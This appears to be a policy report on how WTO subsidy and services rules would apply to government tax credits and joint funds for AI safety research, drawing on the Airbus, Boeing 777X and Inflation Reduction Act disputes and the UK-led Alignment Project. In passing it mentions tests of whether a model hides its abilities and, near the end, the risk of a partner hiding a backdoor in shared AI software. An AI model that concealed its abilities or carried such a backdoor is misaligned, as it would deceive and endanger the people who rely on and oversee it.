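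On 26 October 2020, the WTO authorised the European Union to impose countermeasures, such as extra tariffs, on $4.0 billion a year of trade (UK government, *Trade dispute DS353*, 2022). By then, the only subsidy the judges had found to be causing continuing harm was a Washington State tax cut, so the authorisation did not address the research subsidies. In the case against Airbus, the United States won the right to impose countermeasures of $7.5 billion a year.

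Rubini and Crivelli (2020) reviewed the Airbus ruling in *Flying High in a Plane* and concluded that the judges had read the duty to remove a subsidy's harmful effects in the weakest way possible. The 2012 ruling on Boeing made it fairly easy to prove that a research subsidy had caused harm at some point, but the later rulings made it hard to get a remedy once the research was finished.

### Countervailing duties are faster but smaller

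An importing country can impose a countervailing duty without waiting for a WTO ruling. The SCM Agreement requires the country's officials to finish their investigation within a year in normal cases and within 18 months at most.

The duty cannot exceed the subsidy, however much business the domestic companies have lost. If a robot maker receives a $10 million safety credit and sells $500 million of robots, the subsidy is 2% of sales, so customs could charge at most $2,000 on a $100,000 robot. Investigators must also drop a case if the subsidy is below 1% of the product's value. A 25% credit reaches 1% only if the company spends at least 4% of its sales on qualifying safety research, and few manufacturers are likely to spend that much. However, investigators add together all the subsidies for a product, so a small safety credit could increase a duty imposed mostly because of other aid.

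Governments do count research tax credits in these calculations. In 2013 the United States imposed duties on South Korean washing machines after counting Samsung's research tax credits, among other subsidies. South Korea later won parts of a WTO case about how American officials had set the duties.

### Which AI products the rules reach

The SCM Agreement covers only goods, so it does not apply when a business in Paris pays to use a model running in California. Services fall under a separate WTO treaty, in which some members have promised equal treatment to foreign companies that supply computer services in their territory. A government should therefore be careful about limiting a credit to domestically owned companies.

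Whether the goods rules cover a research subsidy depends on the product in which the rival lost sales. Research is a service, but the goods rules applied to NASA's research contracts because Boeing used the results to sell aircraft.

Computer chips are clearly goods, so a subsidy for research into chips that can report how they are being used would fall under the agreement if it helped a chipmaker win export orders. In practice, the software installed in a robot or a self-driving car counts as part of the good when the machine crosses the border. In a 1997 dispute over Canadian magazines, the appeal judges treated a magazine as a good even though its articles and advertisements had features of services. By the same reasoning, a car is still a good even when much of its value lies in its software.

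It is less clear whether the agreement applies when nothing physical crosses the border. A carmaker might export a car with basic software and later send a safer driving system over the internet, or a developer might sell a model as a file that customers download and run on their own computers. The same file on a disk would pass through customs as a good, but WTO members have disagreed since the late 1990s about how to classify electronically delivered products. Until they settle this, a country complaining about downloaded software would first have to argue that the agreement covers it.

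A subsidised developer may also sell its model to an unrelated robot maker. To put a duty on the robots, an importing country would have to show that the subsidy's benefit had passed to the robot maker, for example through a low price for the model. This would be hard to show if the robot maker had paid the market price.

### Who would the injured rival be?

Suppose an American company makes robots that deliver medicine in hospitals. It spends $40 million developing a method that stops the robots from obeying dangerous instructions, and receives a 25% credit of $10 million. The company keeps the method secret, passes hospitals' safety checks a year before its European competitor and wins $300 million of orders. The competitor has a claim much like Airbus's, because in both cases a subsidy helped a company develop a technology sooner, the technology improved its product, and customers switched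 to it.

If the credit required the company to publish the method, the European competitor could use it too. The American company might still keep a lead of a few months because its engineers already know how to apply the method, but the lost orders would be much harder to trace to the subsidy. Neven and Sykes give an economic reason to prefer this arrangement. If a government would pay for a technology anyway, letting another company use it adds almost no cost, so both Boeing and its competitors should have had it free.

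Much safety research doesn't help to sell anything. Hospitals might pay more for a robot that makes fewer mistakes, but few customers would pay more for a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities. Projects that make a product more reliable or quicker to pass inspection are the most exposed to a trade complaint. They are also the ones companies are most tempted to relabel as safety research, so a government that excludes ordinary product development protects both its budget and its position in a trade dispute.

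### How likely is a challenge?

In *Legality of R&D Subsidies and Its Policy Framework* (2013), Shin and Lee found that governments had challenged research subsidies at the WTO only in aircraft cases. They suggest this is because such subsidies are hard to identify and governments are uneasy about challenging one another's policies. A government that funds its own companies' research has reason to avoid a ruling that such funding is unlawful.

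The aircraft industry was also unusually suited to litigation because two main companies competed for large, well-documented orders and each aircraft stayed on the market for decades. AI developers replace their models every few months. By the time a WTO panel ruled on the head start a subsidy had given a model, that model would probably have been off the market for years. WTO remedies generally address continuing harm, so the competitor would get nothing for the sales it had already lost. The appeal body that might review the panel's ruling also no longer functions.

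A WTO complaint about an AI safety credit therefore seems unlikely. Countervailing duties on cars, robots or chips are a more realistic risk, particularly if the exporter already receives other subsidies. Even then, a safety credit would usually add little to the duty.

Publishing the results probably reduces the risk more than any other condition, if competitors can use them as soon as the subsidised company can. For secret work on dangerous abilities, a government could pay for the tests but leave the company to finance any product based on them. It should also avoid choosing projects for their export prospects. The WTO ruled in a case brought by Brazil that a Canadian technology programme for regional aircraft was a prohibited export subsidy. Shin and Lee conclude that research close to the market with high export potential is especially likely to break the rules.

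An agreement among governments not to challenge one another's safety subsidies might not last, judging by the history of aircraft subsidies. In a 1992 agreement, Europe and the United States each accepted indirect support for the other's aircraft industry, including the benefits of government research, up to 3% of the industry's yearly commercial sales. The United States ended the agreement in 2004, hoping to limit government financing for the Airbus A350, and both sides filed complaints at the WTO within a year.

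## Doing the work at home or buying domestic goods: the Boeing 777X and Inflation Reduction Act rulings

A local-content requirement ties a subsidy to the use of domestic instead of imported goods. A country can challenge one without proving harm, whereas the European Union had to prove that US research subsidies harmed Airbus. A domestic-performance requirement, like the US research credit's rule that the research be done in the United States, is generally lawful.

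A requirement to do work domestically is hard to tell apart from a requirement to use domestic goods when a company makes its own parts. In 2017 WTO judges ruled that a tax cut that kept the assembly of Boeing's wings in Washington State did not also require Boeing to use American wings. In 2026 a WTO panel ruled against US tax credits that paid extra for American steel and components. Under these rulings, a government can generally require AI safety researchers to work within its borders but cannot require them to use domestically made chips.

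### Washington State's tax cut

In November 2013 Washington State offered to extend aerospace tax breaks until 2040 if Boeing built its new 777X there. In *Subsidies and investment promotion reaching new heights in the aviation sector*, Buzard and Delimatsis put the package at more than $8 billion and note that several other states had apparently offered incentives too. The most important tax break for the WTO case was a reduced business tax rate of 0.2904% on aircraft sales. The ordinary rate for manufacturers was 0.484%, so Boeing saved about $194,000 on every $100 million of sales.

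The law set two conditions. First, a manufacturer had to decide to make a new aircraft, including its wings and fuselage, in Washington before the tax breaks could start. State officials confirmed in July 2014 that Boeing had met this condition, and they could not later reverse that confirmation. The second condition continued to apply, and Boeing would lose the lower rate on the 777X if officials found that it had sited any of the aircraft's wing assembly or final assembly outside the state.

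The European Union argued that these conditions amounted to a ban on imported wings. The WTO panel found nothing in the law's wording about imported goods, but it asked the United States how the second condition would work in two hypothetical cases. Boeing would probably keep the lower rate if it kept making wings in Washington and bought more from another manufacturer in the state, but would probably lose the rate if it bought finished wings from abroad. In November 2016 the panel concluded that, in practice, the lower rate depended on using domestic wings.

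The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding in September 2017. It held that Boeing would lose the lower rate because of where assembly took place, whatever the origin of the wings. In its answers to the panel, the United States had given the example of wings assembled in Washington, sent abroad for painting and brought back. The European Union would have called those wings imports, but Boeing would have kept the lower rate. Boeing might also have kept it after assembling a single set of wings elsewhere, because one exception is hardly a decision to site production there. The Appellate Body also criticised the panel for relying almost entirely on predictions about a rule that state officials had never had to apply.

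The judges accepted that a company that has to make wings in Washington will probably put them on its aircraft. But any subsidy for domestic production tends to increase the supply of domestic goods and displace imports. If that were enough to break the ban, the ban would cover ordinary production subsidies, which the SCM Agreement allows unless they cause harm. A complainant therefore has to show that the subsidy requires the use of domestic goods, based on the wording of the law or how the subsidy works in practice.

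By the judges' reasoning, a subsidy could break the ban even if it required a company to buy only half of its parts at home.

### Was the distinction too formal?

Buzard and Delimatsis think the judges took too narrow a view. Aircraft wings are huge and specialised, so it makes sense to build them near where the aircraft is assembled. A company that has to make 777X wings in Washington has little choice but to use them there. The judges said the panel should have looked more carefully at this kind of production chain, but did not do so themselves. Buzard and Delimatsis warn that the ruling makes it hard to challenge a subsidy that favours domestic goods in practice but not in its wording. They also cite the economist and lawyer Alan Sykes, who argues that paying producers and paying buyers can have the same effect on imports.

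This criticism is persuasive for aircraft wings but much less so for research. A safety team in San Francisco can run its experiments on chips from Taiwan and publish its results without making any goods. Requiring the team to work in San Francisco therefore does little to favour American goods. Even a panel that took a broader view than the 2017 judges would probably accept the location rule in a research credit.

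WTO members adopted the Appellate Body's report later that month, which made it binding. But a subsidy with a lawful location rule can still be challenged over the harm it causes. The older Boeing dispute continued over the harm to Airbus from the state's tax cut, worth about $100 million a year according to the Third World Network. The state abolished the reduced rate in 2020.

### The bonus for American steel and components

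The Inflation Reduction Act, the US climate law of 2022, gave tax credits to companies that built renewable power plants or generated electricity from them. A project could earn the basic credit with imported equipment. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) describes two further requirements for earning a bonus. All of the project's structural steel and iron had to be American, and so did a set share of its manufactured components, such as solar panels and battery cells. That share rose from 40% before 2025 to 55% in 2027.

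For a $100 million solar farm with a 30% basic credit, the bonus raised the credit from $30 million to $40 million. The developer would therefore pay up to $10 million more for American steel and components than for imports, which is the kind of distortion the ban is meant to prevent.

China complained to the WTO in March 2024. The United States did not deny that the bonus broke three sets of rules:

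- the SCM Agreement's ban on subsidies that require domestic goods;
- Article III:4 of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which requires members to treat imported goods no less favourably than domestic ones;
- the Agreement on Trade-Related Investment Measures, which applies the GATT rule to conditions on investment.

The panel on the Inflation Reduction Act ruled against the United States on 30 January 2026. The law itself specified where the steel had to come from, so the panel did not need the hypothetical questions that the Boeing panel had needed.

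#### The public-morals defence

The United States defended the bonus only under GATT Article XX(a), which allows measures necessary to protect public morals. It argued that the bonus protected Americans' moral standards against Chinese conduct in the renewable energy industry, including forced labour, theft, coercion and unfair competition.

The panel accepted forced labour and theft as matters of public morals, but not the other two concerns. On unfair competition, it cited evidence that the United States itself used subsidies and executive orders to seek dominance in certain industries, including AI. Naidu notes that this cast doubt on the claim that Americans had a general moral objection to such policies.

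The panel then looked at the purpose of the bonus. The law did not mention morals, and senior officials, including the commerce and treasury secretaries, had defended the credits as a way to secure energy supplies and rebuild American manufacturing. The design of the bonus did not fit the moral argument either. A project built with Chinese steel still earned the basic credit, and steel from Japan or Canada disqualified a project from the bonus just as Chinese steel did. Even under the strictest component rule, up to 45% of the components could come from China.

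The defence failed at this first step, so the panel did not decide whether the bonus was necessary. Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, who thought the exceptions for protecting life and health or conserving natural resources would have been more plausible. Tucker suggested that the Trump administration preferred a losing argument to a serious defence of Biden's climate policy.

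A government that paid AI safety researchers to use domestic chips could try to justify this under the exception for life and health, but it would have to explain why the chips' origin mattered. If its concern was hidden flaws that let an attacker alter a safety test, it could require every chip to pass the same security inspection, wherever it was made. That alternative would make it hard to show that preferring domestic chips was necessary.

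### An appeal that nobody can hear

The panel recommended that the United States withdraw the bonus credits by 1 October 2026. In late February, the United States appealed.

A WTO panel's report binds the losing government only after WTO members adopt it, which they cannot do while an appeal is pending. Three Appellate Body members must hear each appeal, but the United States has blocked new appointments since 2017, and by December 2019 too few members remained to hear a new one. The appeal over the bonus credits therefore stopped the ruling from taking effect, and there is no date for a decision. China cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate, even though the United States never contested the violations.

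The October deadline passed with the appeal still pending, and there is no sign that the United States withdrew the bonus credits because of the ruling. Congress had already cut back the law's clean energy support in July 2025 for reasons unrelated to the dispute. It ended a tax credit for electric cars that China had also challenged, and China dropped that part of its complaint.

On 24 November 2026, Colombia, speaking for 132 WTO members, asked the membership to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body, the group's 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to. Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would prevent a losing government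 from blocking a ruling by appealing it.

#### Who can still enforce a ruling

The European Union, China, Japan, Britain and some other members have agreed to use arbitration in place of the missing appeals, but the United States has not. If Britain offered a safety credit that required British chips, the European Union could challenge it and obtain a binding decision. It could not obtain one against an American credit if the United States appealed.

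In 2021 the European Union also passed a law that lets it retaliate when a government blocks a ruling by appealing and refuses arbitration. China could retaliate without the WTO's permission too, but it would be breaking the rules itself.

Governments still bring cases and negotiate over the results. LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026) reports that a new panel will hear China's complaint that Indian incentives for batteries, car parts and electric vehicles favour domestic goods. In a separate case about Turkish measures on electric vehicles, China and Turkey have asked other WTO members to delay adopting a panel report while they look for a settlement.

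Naidu argues that WTO members can enforce the ban on local-content requirements only against countries too weak to ignore it. This fairly describes the American case but is too broad as a general claim, because the European Union, a powerful member, has accepted binding arbitration. That commitment may soon matter, because the EU's Industrial Accelerator Act, in which Naidu sees the same preference for local goods, has already drawn formal challenges at the WTO.

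The United States currently runs little risk of WTO-authorised retaliation for adding a local-content requirement to an AI safety credit. But companies would make long-term purchases to qualify for the credit, and they might lose it if WTO members restored appeals or made panel reports final. Solar developers that budgeted for the American bonus already face that uncertainty.

### Four conditions on an AI safety credit

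The table applies the rulings to four conditions a government might attach to a credit for AI safety research. The services column draws on a separate WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A credit marked safe could still face a complaint if it harmed another country's trade in goods.

| Condition | Rules on goods | Rules on services | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff must work in the country | Allowed, because the condition concerns where people work | Some risk if the rule excludes research bought from foreign firms | Mostly safe |
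| Computing must run in domestic data centres | Allowed if the data centres can use imported chips | Greater risk, because the rule excludes foreign cloud services | Doubtful |
| Chips must be made at home | Banned, even if the condition applies only to a bonus | Does not change the result | Prohibited |
| Results must be published | Allowed, because the condition does not favour domestic goods | Allowed if foreign firms can use the results on equal terms | Safe |

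The rule on chips would be unlawful even though chips do not become part of a safety researcher's results. In the 777X case, the judges said that "goods" could include tools used in production as well as parts of the finished product. A chip that runs an experiment is such a tool. If a government paid a 25% credit for all safety research and another 5% for research run on domestic chips, the extra 5% would break the ban. The basic credit would still be allowed, and China likewise did not challenge the basic clean energy credits.

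A company that rents computing power might argue that the cloud provider uses the chips and the company only buys a service. This could have some force under the SCM Agreement, because the judges described the ban in terms of goods used by the company that receives the subsidy. But it would probably fail under GATT Article III:4, because a rule that rewards cloud providers for installing domestic chips still puts imported chips at a disadvantage.

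Governments can subsidise chip factories at home, so a country could pay a manufacturer to make chips and also pay a laboratory to do safety research, as long as the laboratory was free to buy its chips abroad. Other countries could still complain that either subsidy harmed them, though a complaint about the factory subsidy is far more likely.

A rule on data centres could also hide a preference for domestic goods. Suppose a government required safety research to run on approved servers, approved only domestically made ones and refused to test any others. The rule would not mention imports, but a panel could infer from how it worked that companies had to use domestic servers. The case for a violation would be much weaker if foreign manufacturers could apply on equal terms and some failed the test. After the 777X ruling, a complainant would need evidence of how officials made their decisions.

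### Does the GATT exemption for domestic producers cover tax credits?

GATT Article III forbids members from favouring domestic goods through internal taxes and regulations. Paragraph 8(b) exempts "the payment of subsidies exclusively to domestic producers". In the 777X case, the judges took this as further evidence that a government may subsidise domestic production without breaking the ban on subsidies that require the use of domestic goods.

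An ordinary tax credit probably falls outside the exception. In the 1997 dispute over Canadian magazines, the judges held that paragraph 8(b) covers payments that involve government spending. Buzard and Delimatsis read the decision as excluding tax reductions for domestic products. The judges in the 777X case did not discuss whether Washington State's lower tax rate counted as a payment, because they used the exception only to interpret the SCM Agreement.

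A refundable credit is easier to defend as a payment, at least in part. If a company owes $4 million in tax and receives a $10 million credit, the government cancels the tax bill and pays the company the remaining $6 million. A panel might treat only the $6 million as a payment. WTO judges do not seem to have ruled on such a case, so a government that wanted a clearer legal position could pay a grant instead.

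The question has limited bearing on AI safety subsidies. A credit that only requires researchers to work at home does not put imported goods at a disadvantage, so it should not need the exception. The exception does little to protect a credit that requires domestic chips, because the judges in the 777X case said that a subsidy covered by paragraph 8(b) can still break the SCM Agreement's ban. The exception also does not apply to services.

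### Foreign research services

Suppose an American developer hires a firm in London to test its model for dangerous abilities. The US research credit excludes the fee, but would cover part of it if a similar firm did the work in San Francisco. WTO law protects the London firm much less than European law protected foreign laboratories in the Fournier case.

The services agreement's national treatment duty requires a member to treat foreign services no less favourably than its own. It applies only in the sectors the member has listed in its schedule of commitments, and the member can attach exceptions. WTO judges have held that the duty covers rules that discriminate in practice as well as those that do so openly. It mainly matters when a company buys research from another firm, because a company that uses its own staff is not buying a research service.

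The European Union's schedule leaves the EU and its members "unbound" on subsidies for research and development, meaning that they have made no promise of equal treatment for these subsidies. A French or German credit could therefore exclude researchers in London or San Francisco without breaching the schedule. This exception applies to all the sectors in the schedule, so it should also cover a rule that computing for subsidised research take place in Europe.

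A European credit might still seem to discriminate between foreign countries if it covered a laboratory in Lisbon but not one in London. The agreement normally requires a member to treat all other members' services alike, but makes an exception for countries in a broad economic union.

The United States' schedule includes a broad commitment on computer services. That commitment probably does not cover research and development, which members normally list under a separate heading. A complaint about the London firm would therefore depend partly on whether a panel treated safety testing as a computer service or as research. Testing looks more like a computer service when the firm runs a standard test on a customer's model, and more like research when it invents a new test. Cloud computing is easier to classify as a computer service, so a rule requiring American data centres would be more open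 to challenge than one requiring American researchers.

The United States would also have several other defences. One relies on guidelines that WTO members used to draw up their schedules, under which national treatment does not require a government to extend benefits to suppliers located abroad. WTO judges have used the guidelines to interpret commitments, but the guidelines are not binding. A complainant could also answer that a promise to admit services from abroad means little if the government can pay customers to avoid them.

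Tax credits have extra protection. One member cannot bring a national-treatment complaint against another over a measure that falls within a double-taxation treaty between them. The United States has such treaties with Britain, Japan, China and most other countries with large AI industries. Another exception allows different treatment if it aims to make direct taxes, such as corporate income tax, fair or effective. A grant to a company would have neither defence, so the same location rule could carry more legal risk in a grant than in a tax credit.

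National treatment under this agreement also does not apply when a government buys services for its own use. A ministry that needs tests of dangerous AI abilities could hire only domestic firms without breaking the rule, though it might have separate obligations under agreements on government purchasing. The exception would not apply if the ministry paid private developers to hire those firms.

### Security exceptions

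Now that the public-morals defence has failed, Galbraith and Wu expect governments to rely more on national security. GATT Article XXI lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. The services agreement has a similar exception.

The United States invoked Article XXI in USTR's *U.S. Integrated Executive Summary* (2025) to defend a rule that denied the electric-car credit to supply chains involving a "foreign entity of concern". The panel did not rule on that defence, because China had dropped its complaint about the credit.

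WTO panels have generally let governments judge what their security requires, but have reviewed whether an emergency exists. The United States rejects that review and wants each government to decide for itself. It is also unsettled whether a GATT exception can excuse a subsidy that the SCM Agreement bans.

A security defence would be strongest for a rule about the chips used in secret tests of whether a model could help build a weapon, if the government feared that a particular supplier had tampered with its chips. It would be much weaker for a rule requiring all safety research to use domestically made chips, especially if the rule excluded chips from close allies.

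## Paying together: the Alignment Project and proposals for common funds

Governments can also pay into a common fund that selects and gives grants to researchers in several countries. The main example in AI safety is the Alignment Project, a grant fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most powerful AI models before release. The project pays for research on alignment and control (stopping an AI system from doing harm even when it tries to).

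### The money and the terms

The fund opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, its first backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the non-profit Schmidt Sciences and two British public funders. Amazon also offered up to £5 million of cloud computing credits, but it is unclear whether the £15 million includes these credits.

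OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several private funders joined the Alignment Project in February 2026, bringing its funding to £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and accepted 60. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, they received an average of £450,000 each. The winners are in eight countries and include economists at Yale and MIT, physicists at Stanford, and LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded.

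The UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for the summer of 2026. But according to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. In October the government announced plans to give the institute another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). It is not clear that any of this will go to researchers abroad.

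Applicants could work in any country and hold any nationality, as long as their organisation passed financial and legal checks. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that universities and non-profits typically receive grants, which cover all eligible costs, while companies may instead receive venture capital in exchange for shares. Under British subsidy law, an organisation that sells goods or services may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in small public grants over three financial years.

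The Alignment Project has no general requirement to publish. Each funder can set its own terms, and investors may want to keep commercially sensitive results private. Researchers own what they produce, but the project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and can pass that licence on to others. The licence is most useful when a researcher holds a patent and less useful for a method that the researcher never describes in public, although every grantee must send the project a final report on the findings.

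This is looser than the American proposal for a 25% tax credit, which would make publication a condition of payment, but most grantees are probably academics who want to publish anyway. Selectors also judged proposals partly on how the findings would reach the people who need them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

### Why Britain pays for researchers abroad

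The British government denies a tax credit for most contractors abroad, but it helps run a fund that pays professors in California. One difference is that grants give it more control over the cost. A tax credit goes to every company that qualifies, while a grant panel can stop when the money runs out and can turn down a foreign team that is no better than a British one.

Ministers gave several reasons for the fund. They expect alignment research to protect national security and make people trust AI enough to use it, and they want Britain to remain a leader in the field. The first two benefits do not depend on where the researchers live. If a method from Stanford makes chatbots more reliable, British hospitals can use it too.

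Britain leads by running the fund. An expert at the institute helps each shortlisted applicant improve their proposal, and grantees typically speak to their expert every month. British officials can therefore learn about promising work abroad well before it is published. This early knowledge is one of the private benefits that can persuade a small country to pay for a global public good. A domestic location rule would have reduced it by excluding most of the applicants.

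The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a separate Challenge Fund, also open to researchers worldwide, with awards of up to £200,000. So the Alignment Project's openness was not just a concession to foreign partners.

The United States government is not among the backers, although American universities receive grants and American companies help to fund them. The announcements do not show which funder pays for which project, and OpenAI's money may well have covered some of the American grants, so the United States is not clearly free-riding on Britain.

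### New money or relabelled money?

A joint fund adds to safety research only if its partners spend more than they would have separately. The announcements give cash figures for just two partners, OpenAI and Canada, whose contributions total less than a quarter of the £27 million.

OpenAI's £5.6 million is the clearest case of added money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the grant gives the company no influence over selection and lets the fund support more projects that reviewers have already vetted. At the average award, it would pay for about 12 projects. OpenAI might have spent the same money on outside researchers in another way, but it did not simply relabel an existing project.

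Canada's contribution looks much more like relabelling. The Government of Canada (2025) promised C$1 million through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) specified that this money was for Canadian research. Four Canadian projects won C$165,000 each for one year, with a possible second year. They brought the number of projects in Canada's own safety research programme to sixteen (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). That programme already had a C$27 million budget in February 2025, five months before the Alignment Project began (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*).

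Canada may therefore have spent 4% of an existing budget on projects that count towards two programmes. It could still have gained, because its researchers got expert advice and access to computing, and the money may have moved to alignment from other safety topics.

The other partners are harder to judge. Schmidt Sciences (2025) said its participation built on a programme that had already given more than $10 million to 27 projects, but did not say how much it was adding. A joint fund could settle this by asking each partner to publish its total spending on safety research before and after joining. Without those figures, the fund's size of £27 million does not show how much extra research it caused.

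### Proposals for something larger

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, have asked for far more funding. In 2023 they called on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. At a meeting in Venice in 2024, they proposed several global funds for safety and verification research, which would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research. Verification here means methods that let one country check another's claims about its AI systems without seeing its secrets.

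The Venice statement does not set each country's share or limit where the money may go. If the world spent $100 billion a year on AI research, 1% would be $1 billion, nearly 30 times the Alignment Project's total funding.

Others want a shared laboratory modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre near Geneva. Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested an "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), which would give researchers the computing power and access to advanced models that few universities have. They did not say what each country would pay, and they worried that the laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most powerful systems. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI*, a more ambitious blueprint with an estimated cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over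 the first three years. This laboratory would build advanced AI as well as study its safety, so most of the money would not be a safety subsidy.

A shared laboratory has a built-in location rule, because much of the money goes to the place that hosts it. Members therefore compete to be the host.

The latest call came in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set such a pace. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the letter but mentions neither a budget nor a rule about where the work would take place.

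Their own model suggests why governments might pay for these tools. Two companies each decide how fast to advance, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Suppose racing at full speed raises both companies' profits by 20% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing company. If the risk is constant once AI is ahead of safety research, keeping pace with safety research is more profitable for both companies than racing only when that risk is at least 10% a year. If safety research advances three-quarters as fast, the threshold falls to 5%.

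Money that speeds up safety research could therefore reduce the danger directly and also make companies more willing to hold back. The second effect is uncertain. In the model, both racing and pacing can be stable over a range of risks, and a race remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance. Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest systems for longer, which is an argument for spending some of the money on verification.

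### Coordinating national tax credits

No one seems to have published a proposal for countries to match one another's tax credits for AI safety, recognise research that qualifies in another country or agree on a minimum credit rate. The global minimum tax coordinates how little tax a large company can pay, but does not require any country to subsidise research.

In 2016, the European Commission proposed a common research subsidy as part of its plan for a shared corporate tax base. Companies could have deducted an extra 50% of their research costs up to €20 million, and an extra 25% above that. The plan needed the agreement of every member state, which it never got, and the Commission later withdrew it.

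A common minimum rate for safety credits would stop a government from leaving the whole cost to others. Stopping governments from outbidding one another for the same researchers would require a maximum rate as well. Wilson found that American states mostly took research from their neighbours, which suggests that the maximum could matter just as much.

Matching works badly once a large country has already paid for most of the research. In the earlier example, another dollar would then have been worth less than 12 cents to the country with a 3% share of the loss. The large country would have to add nearly $8 to each dollar the small country contributed for it to gain by contributing.

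Recognising one another's research looks the most practical. If British officials certified a project in London as safety research, American officials could accept the certificate instead of repeating the assessment, and each government could still decide how much to pay. Research agencies already do something similar with grants. For some joint projects, either the US National Science Foundation or UK Research and Innovation reviews the proposal for both, and each then pays the researchers in its own country. A shared definition would also make it easier to spot a company that moved a safety project between countries to collect a better credit. But if one country certified ordinary product development as safety research, every government that accepted its certificates would subsidise that work too.

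### Three ways to share the bill

CERN charges its 25 member states in proportion to their national income. The members pay for one set of machines, and CERN chooses its experiments largely on scientific merit. But it also tracks which countries win its supply contracts. If a company's bid is close to the lowest and its country has won too few contracts, the company may get a chance to match the lowest bid.

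The European Space Agency (ESA) goes much further and tries to place contracts in each country in proportion to what that country paid. Members pay for some activities according to national income and choose how much to put into others. If a country provides 10% of the money and its companies receive 9% of the contracts by value, its "return coefficient" is 0.9. This lets ministers tell voters that the money returns to their own country, but ESA sometimes has to divide work among more companies than a project needs.

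Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, lets countries outside the Union pay to take part. An associated country's payment depends mainly on the size of its economy, and its researchers compete for most grants on the same terms as everyone else. Britain joined on this basis in 2024. Under its agreement, Britain receives compensation if its researchers win grants worth at least 16% less than it paid in.

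#### One fund and three countries

Suppose three countries consider a $100 million fund for ten safety projects at $10 million each. Country A has 50% of their combined income, B has 30% and C has 20%. They pay in those proportions under all three rules. Of the ten best teams, five are in A, one is in B and four are in C.

Each of these teams would produce $24 million of expected protection for the three countries together, while a second-choice team would produce $16 million. The countries share the protection according to income, and they receive it whether or not they belong to the fund, because the researchers publish their results. A project is also worth $6 million in jobs and skills to the country where it takes place. Only researchers from member countries can receive money from the fund, which shrinks if a country leaves.

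Under the CERN rule, the ten best teams all move to a laboratory in A. Under the ESA rule, B must get three projects and C only two, so two second-choice teams in B replace two of the best teams in C. Under the Horizon rule, the best teams win wherever they are. The table shows what B and C gain, minus their payments, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Total protection if all join | B stays | B leaves | C stays | C leaves |
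|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared laboratory in A (CERN) | 240 | 42 | 50.4 | 28 | 35.2 |
| Contracts in proportion to payments (ESA) | 224 | 55.2 | 50.4 | 36.8 | 35.2 |
| Open competition (Horizon Europe) | 240 | 48 | 50.4 | 52 | 35.2 |

With a shared laboratory, B and C would both rather leave, and A would carry on alone with five projects that produce $120 million of protection. With open competition, C stays because it has excellent teams, but B leaves because most of its money goes abroad. The remaining seven projects produce $168 million of protection. Only the ESA rule keeps all three countries in, and it produces the most protection, $224 million, even though two of the teams are second-rate.

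But open competition needs only a small change. If A and C together paid an extra $3 million to reduce B's bill, B would gain $51 million by staying, and the fund could keep all ten of the best teams and the full $240 million of protection. Britain's safeguard in Horizon Europe works roughly this way. In this example, capping a country's losses costs much less than guaranteeing it a proportional share of the work.

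The result depends on the invented value of local jobs and skills. If a project were worth less than $5.2 million to its host, C would leave even under the ESA rule. The example also understates the reason to stay in CERN. Physicists cannot do the same experiments without CERN's machines, so a country that leaves loses something it cannot easily replace. Members of a safety laboratory that published everything would not have this reason to stay, unless it also offered them computing power or access to models that they could not get elsewhere.

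The Alignment Project mixes these approaches. Its call for applications was open to researchers everywhere, but each funder could score proposals by its own criteria, and Canada reserved its contribution for Canadians. For Canada, the fund therefore worked almost like ESA with a return coefficient of 1. Canada might not have joined without this restriction, which did little harm because its contribution was only 2% of the total. If Britain and the large companies had insisted on the same terms, the fund would have been a set of national programmes with a shared application form.

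### Paying together with rivals

None of the Alignment Project's listed backers is Chinese. A global fund like the one the scientists in Venice proposed would probably have to include China, and China and the United States would each worry about what the other might learn.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* divides this worry into four risks. Joint research could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. An example of the first risk is a common training method in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce answers they prefer. Developers use this method to make models safer, but it also makes them more useful.

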